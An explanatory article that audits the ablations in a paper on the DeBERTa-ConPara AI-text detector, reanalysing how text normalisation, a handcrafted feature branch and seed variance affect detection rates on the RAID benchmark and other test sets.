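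## A published detector worked through step by step

Mohamed Mady and three colleagues first reported an ablation in which cleaning a text's characters seemed to improve their AI-text detector by 13 points. After a larger study, they concluded that the 13-point difference reflected something other than the benefit of cleaning. The final paper, *DeBERTa-ConPara*, appeared in October 2026 and gives both results.

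The core of the detector is DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 1.55 million English texts, half written by humans and half by AI. Normalisation cleans the input by converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones, straightening quotation marks, stripping accents, deleting invisible characters and collapsing repeated spaces. An optional feature branch takes 30 measurements of a text, such as its readability and the variety of its vocabulary. A gate, a single number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the branch counts in the verdict.

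The main test is RAID, which also supplied about a third of the training texts. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 14,971 human documents from eight domains, such as news, recipes and poetry, and had 11 language models write counterparts. Every text comes in twelve versions, one unaltered and eleven attacked. The attacks are fixed, because the attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one try. A tenth of the data has hidden labels, and detector builders submit their scores to a public leaderboard.

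The leaderboard sets a separate threshold for each domain. The hidden test has 672,000 rows, which matches 1,600 human documents, each with 34 AI counterparts, with every human and AI document in twelve versions. That gives 200 human documents per domain, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to two documents and their attacked copies.

### The first ablation

The submitted paper compared two variants of an earlier, smaller detector that lacked the feature branch. At 1% FPR, the variant that normalised test texts caught 92.05% of AI texts, compared with 78.76% for the variant that did not. A reader would naturally conclude that normalisation supplied the 13.29-point difference.

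But Mady and colleagues had already normalised the training texts for both variants. The variant "without normalisation" was therefore trained on text with no look-alike letters or invisible characters, then tested on text that contained them. They now attribute the gap to this mismatch. In effect, they had run a switch-off ablation but interpreted it as a retrained one. A builder who left normalisation out entirely would train on raw text, which in RAID includes attacked examples.

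### Eight variants on the hidden test

The new study independently varies whether the training text is normalised, whether the test text is normalised, and whether the feature branch is present. The table gives the TPR of all eight variants on the hidden test.

| Training text | Test text | 1% FPR, no branch | 1% FPR, with branch | 5% FPR, no branch | 5% FPR, with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
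| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% | 94.72% | 99.01% | 99.02% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 93.64% | 98.39% | 98.83% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% | 87.45% | 98.50% | 98.84% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% | 75.59% | 86.14% | 92.76% |

Mady and colleagues recommend the system with 96.57%, which trains on raw text, normalises test text and has no feature branch.

The table also shows that normalising both training and test text, as the submitted design did, brought little or no benefit over leaving the text alone. Without the branch, a detector that normalises everything catches 94.52%, and one that never normalises catches 93.78%, a difference of 0.74 points. Switching normalisation off only at test time, as in the first ablation, lowers the detection rate by 15.04 points. With the branch, the detector that never normalises does better than the one that always does, by 6.19 points.

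At 5% FPR, six of the eight variants score between 98.39% and 99.02%, which is too close to tell them apart easily. Several teams in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition on RAID, also caught over 99% of AI texts at that rate. AUROC is no better a guide. The fully normalised variant with the branch has a higher AUROC than the fully raw variant without it (99.48% against 99.35%), but its detection rate at 1% FPR is 6 points lower. The stricter 1% threshold separates the variants but makes the scores less stable.

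### How cleaning deleted the attacked examples

Normalising the training text did harm because a later step removes duplicates. Normalisation turns some attacked versions of a text back into the exact original, and the program that builds the training set then discards them as duplicates. In a matched sample of 1,892 rows, Mady and colleagues found only 1,223 distinct texts after normalisation, a loss of 35.4%.

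They name three attacks that vanish in this way: look-alike letters, invisible characters and extra spaces. RAID's paragraph attack probably vanishes too, because Dugan and colleagues describe it as only putting line breaks between sentences, which collapsing the spaces undoes. That would make four versions out of twelve, or 33%, which is closer to the measured loss than three out of twelve.

The raw training set thus contains a form of adversarial training that nobody had listed as a component. Normalising the training text removed it.

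### Dividing 17 points between two changes

Among the variants without the feature branch, the worst scores 79.48% and the best 96.57%. The best differs from the worst in being trained on raw text and tested on normalised text, and these two changes together add 17.09 points. How much of that gain is credited to each change depends on which is made first.

| Change | Gain when made first | Gain when made last (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
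|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise the test text | 15.04 | 2.79 | 8.92 |
| Train on raw text | 14.30 | 2.05 | 8.18 |
| Total | 29.34 | 4.84 | 17.09 |

(The Shapley values add up to 17.09 before rounding.)

Removing each change on its own from the best system loses 2.79 and 2.05 points, a total of only 4.84 of the 17.09 points gained with both. The interaction is 96.57 − 93.78 − 94.52 + 79.48 = −12.25 points, which means the changes are largely redundant, as either one gives the detector a way to cope with odd characters.

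The Shapley values divide up the whole 17.09 points, but they start from a system nobody would choose to build, with normalised training text and raw test text. The obvious starting point is the plain fine-tuned model, which a reviewer had requested as a baseline. It uses raw text throughout and scores 93.78%. From there, normalising the test text adds 2.79 points, and normalising the training text as well removes 2.05 of them. The Shapley value of 8.92 for test-time normalisation is the average of 2.79 and 15.04, and most of the 15.04 comes from repairing damage that normalised training caused.

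The shares change when the feature branch is present. Test-time normalisation accounts for 11.86 points when it is the first change made and 1.08 when it is the last, while raw training accounts for 18.05 and 7.27. The Shapley values are then 6.47 and 12.66, so raw training gets about twice the credit instead of slightly less than half. Each row depends on single training runs, which limits how much we can conclude from the difference.

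### Two attacks out of twelve

The average over RAID also hides where the gain comes from. These are TPRs at 1% FPR without the feature branch, for six of the twelve categories:

| Test texts | Normalised training, raw test | Raw training, raw test | Normalised training, normalised test | Raw training, normalised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Look-alike letters | 11.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
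| Invisible characters | 1.1% | 73.8% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Extra spaces | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Synonyms | 93.3% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Paraphrase | 82.8% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 89.6% |

In the detector trained on raw text, normalising the test text raises detection by 11.2 points for look-alike letters and 23.2 for invisible characters. Averaged over twelve categories of equal size, these two gains contribute 2.9 points, slightly more than the overall gain of 2.79. Detection falls by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of the other categories. The overall gain therefore depends largely on RAID's mix of attacks. A platform where nobody uses these two attacks would gain nothing from normalisation, while one where half of the AI texts contain invisible characters would gain about 12 points.

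Normalisation raises detection of paraphrased texts by only 0.7 points after raw training and 0.3 after normalised training, which is unsurprising because a paraphrase contains no odd characters. The recommended system scores lowest on paraphrased texts, 7 points below its score on unattacked texts.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports in its abstract that detection of the two character attacks rises from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%. That comparison changes both the training text and the test text. In an appendix, the paper attributes most of the gain to training on attacked examples and the rest to normalisation. For look-alike letters, this is true only if the training is added first, in which case it adds 74.7 points and normalisation adds 11.2. If normalisation is added first, it adds 84.4 points and the training adds 1.5.

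Once the test text is normalised, the detector catches texts altered by either attack exactly as well as unattacked texts, because the classifier receives the same texts. Mady and colleagues write that normalisation eliminates these attacks, which is true of the characters in RAID because their conversion table evidently covers them all. They did not test characters missing from the table. Only the training on raw text could help against those, so the two defences may be less redundant against an adaptive attacker than they are here.

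Normalisation may help other detectors too. Mady and colleagues put the same normalisation in front of Fast-DetectGPT, which has no classifier trained on labelled texts. Its AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with invisible characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alike letters. In the other ten categories, it changed by between −0.025 and +0.005. Differences in training data can't explain this result, so it is more direct evidence for test-time normalisation than the comparison between trained models. The benefit still depends on the detector and its settings. In Shill and Nandi's tests, look-alike letters made a version of Fast-DetectGPT catch more AI texts.

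They also trained BERT and RoBERTa on the raw texts, but tested them only with normalisation. On the hidden test, BERT caught 90.54% and RoBERTa 71.23% at 1% FPR. These results rank the three language models but don't repeat the ablation, which would require testing without normalisation. There is reason to expect a similar weakness in BERT and RoBERTa, because all three models break a word with look-alike letters into three to four times as many pieces as usual.

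### The feature branch

The feature branch lowers detection in all four conditions at 1% FPR but raises it in all four at 5%. Mady and colleagues conclude from the 1% results that the branch never helps. Most of the loss at 1% comes from one domain, as the differences below show. A positive number means that the branch helps.

| Training text | Test text | All domains, 1% FPR | Poetry, 1% FPR | Average of the other seven, 1% FPR | All domains, 5% FPR |
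|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Normalised | −7.07 | −49.8 | −1.0 | +0.34 |
| Normalised | Raw | −3.89 | −40.9 | +1.4 | +6.62 |
| Raw | Raw | −0.14 | −7.8 | +0.9 | +0.44 |
| Raw | Normalised | −1.85 | −12.1 | −0.4 | +0.01 |

In the fully normalised condition, the branch cuts detection of AI poems from 87.9% to 38.1%. Poetry alone accounts for 6.2 of the 7.07 points. Outside poetry, the branch helps in two conditions and hurts in two. Excluding the worst domain after seeing the results is not a valid way to estimate the average effect, but it shows that the effect is consistently negative only when poetry is included.

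Mady and colleagues suggest that poems break the usual patterns of sentence length and punctuation, so the branch is confidently wrong about them. But if the branch only made AI poems look human, detection should also fall at 5% FPR, and there the two variants are almost equal, at 98.5% and 98.6%. The branch more likely gives very high scores to a few human poems. The test has only 200 human poems, so two or three of them can raise the 1% threshold above the scores of most AI poems without changing the 5% threshold.

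RoBERTa, which has no feature branch, had the same problem on book summaries, where it detected 35.45% of AI texts at 1% FPR and 99.13% at 5%. Detection can therefore collapse in one domain at the strict threshold for reasons unrelated to handcrafted features, and one training run isn't enough to show that the branch caused the collapse on poetry.

In tests outside RAID, the branch sometimes raised detection and sometimes lowered it. On M4GT-Bench, which was not used in training, it raised TPR at 1% FPR from 94.55% to 97.67% with normalised training. With raw training, TPR was 96.70% with the branch and 93.59% without it, but the variant without the branch also normalised its test texts. The branch lowered detection by 23.4 points on SemEval-2024 and by 7.7 points on rewritten texts from HC3 Plus, a collection of human and ChatGPT writing. Mady and colleagues call the branch unpredictable,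 which fits the evidence better than their statement that it never helps.

Their earlier paper this year, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, credited the same kind of measurements with better performance on unfamiliar texts. The two results need not conflict, because the earlier detectors were trained on about 148,000 texts, all from HC3 Plus, and combined the measurements with the language model in a different way. Handcrafted measurements may help a detector with narrow training data and become unnecessary when it has ten times as much. The earlier study also used a different score, balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, which a few high-scoring human poems would barely affect.

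### Why setting the inputs to zero is not removal

Mady and colleagues also tried switching the branch off in a trained detector, using 20,000 texts. Before the 30 measurements reach the classifier, a layer multiplies them by learned weights and adds a learned constant, the bias. In its simplest form,

output = weight × input + bias.

With a weight of 2 and a bias of 0.5, an input of 0 gives an output of 0.5. Setting the measurements to zero therefore leaves the bias in place, and the branch still affects the verdict. In this detector, the remaining effect was 0.172 on the classifier's raw scores, before they were converted to probabilities.

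Setting the branch's output to zero after this layer does silence it, and so does setting the gate to zero. Either way, the product of the gate and the output is zero, and the two methods gave identical scores on every text. This agreement is a useful check that the removal acted where it should.

Silencing the branch changed the raw scores by 1.751 on average, ten times the leftover bias, but barely changed their order. AUROC stayed almost the same (0.99326 against 0.99336), and TPR at 1% FPR fell by only 0.40 points. A model trained without the branch scored 92.30% on this check, against 92.31% with it. Both the switch-off and retraining results show that the branch does little on familiar texts, so the disagreement is about unfamiliar texts and the strict threshold.

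### Cleaner text or fewer texts

Mady and colleagues' "training text" factor changes several things at once. The normalised training set has no odd characters, plainer typography in its ordinary texts and about 35% fewer RAID rows than the raw one. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the factor as normalisation combined with data loss.

If 35% is right, about 188,000 rows disappeared, or 12% of the whole training set. The actual loss may be smaller, because the training set includes all the available human texts from RAID but only about 7% of the AI ones. Unless the sampling kept all versions of a text together, many attacked AI texts may have had no matching version in the set, and normalisation would have turned them into ordinary AI texts without making them duplicates. Most of the deleted rows would then be human, which would also shift the balance of the classes. A count of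 human and AI rows for each variant would show whether this happened.

The confounding hardly matters for the two character attacks. When the test text is raw, training on raw text raises detection of look-alike letters from 11% to 86%. Extra rows of ordinary text could not plausibly produce that gain, because they don't contain those letters.

The case is much weaker when the test text is normalised. Training on raw text then adds 2.05 points overall, but it also adds 1.54 points on unattacked texts, so three quarters of the gain is unrelated to attacks. It raises detection of paraphrased texts by 6.5 points, even though normalisation deletes no paraphrases from the training set. More data, the class balance, the typography or chance could explain these gains.

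### How far the pairing argument goes

Three training runs of one configuration, with different seeds, spanned 10.68 points of TPR at 1% FPR on the hidden test, so their standard deviation is between 5.3 and 6.2 points. If the runs in the factorial vary independently and by as much, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 8 points. On that basis, the 2.05 points for raw training and even the 7.07 points for the branch could be due to chance.

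Mady and colleagues reply that the full spread doesn't apply because their comparisons are paired, with the same source texts and seed and only one factor changed. They add that they couldn't measure the paired variation without repeating the factorial experiment.

The reply is right about test-time normalisation. The eight variants come from only four trained models, each tested on raw and on normalised text. Both scores for a model come from the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gap between them. The 2.79-point gap is real for that trained model on that test, although another seed might give a different figure.

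The reply is much less convincing for the training text and the branch, because a shared seed doesn't keep two training runs alike once the data or the network changes. Pairing may remove some of the variation, but nobody has measured how much.

Agreement across the four conditions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mady and colleagues rely on the branch's effect being negative in all four, but those results come from two pairs of trained models. If the branch had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favour either side, both pairs would be negative a quarter of the time.

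They also argue that their effects are large compared with the spread, and give raw training, at 2.05 to 18.05 points, as an example, but only the top of that range is large enough. The 49.8 points on poetry are well above 10.68, but 10.68 is the spread of an average over eight domains. A single domain's threshold rests on two human documents, so its result could vary much more. The validation results are another reason for caution, because RoBERTa beat BERT by 9 points at 1% FPR on the group's own RAID validation texts but lost by 19 on the hidden test.

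### Results outside RAID

On ordinary texts from HC3 Plus and MAGE, two of the collections used in training, the four variants without the branch have nearly the same average balanced accuracy, between 93.14% and 93.55%. The variant that is best on RAID has the lowest average, though the gap is too small to matter. Normalising the test text left AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR unchanged to four decimal places, because these collections contain no character attacks for it to undo. This agrees with the attack breakdown and shows that the defence barely reduces performance on such English texts. It doesn't show how the detector would perform on a language that uses accents or another alphabet.

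Training on more attacked data didn't clearly help. Mady and colleagues trained the recommended system on the complete RAID training set, which has about six times as many attacked examples. The system's TPR at 1% FPR rose by 0.55 points on the hidden test but fell by 3.42 points on MAGE texts that neither training set contained.

The effect of the paraphrase training and contrastive loss that gave the detector its name is also unresolved. In the submitted version, adding both lowered TPR at 5% FPR on RAID from 97.65% to 95.88%. The abstract extends this result to the best configuration, but the published tests used the older system, which had a smaller language model and normalised training text.

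### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|
| Normalisation was worth 13 points in the submitted system | Rejected, because the comparison measured a mismatch between training and test text |
| Normalising test text repairs RAID's look-alike letters and invisible characters | Well supported, including in a second kind of detector |
| A detector trained only on normalised text fails on those attacks if the test text is raw | Well supported, with drops of over 80 points |
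| Training on raw text still helps when the test text is normalised | Open, since 2.05 points could come from chance or the amount of data |
| The recommended system is the best of the eight | Open, with a lead of 1.85 points over the next variant |
| The feature branch never helps | Rejected as a general claim, because it helps on M4GT-Bench and at 5% FPR |
| The feature branch ruins detection of AI poems | Open, with one training run per variant and 200 human poems |
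| Paraphrase training and contrastive loss don't help the recommended system | Untested on that system |

The most useful next step would be to train the four models again with five new seeds each, which would take 20 runs. Testing every model on both raw and normalised text would add little work. Two more variants would be enough to test whether the amount of data matters. One would train on normalised text but keep the duplicates, so that it has as many rows as the raw version. The other would train on raw text without the character-attacked rows. If the first variant did as well on normalised test text as training on raw text does, the 2.05 points would come from the extra rows. If the second did as badly on raw test text as training on normalised text does, that would confirm that the attacked examples provide the protection. Running both variants with five seeds each would bring the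 total to 30 runs.

More seeds alone won't show whether the small effects are real. With a standard deviation near 6 points, five runs of each variant could establish only differences of about 8 points or more. Mady and colleagues attribute much of this spread to the measure, because balanced accuracy varied far less between seeds. A few thousand human texts per domain would make the 1% threshold much steadier. For poetry, scoring that many human poems with the existing models, without retraining, would show whether the 49.8-point loss is a real weakness or the result of two or three unusual poems.
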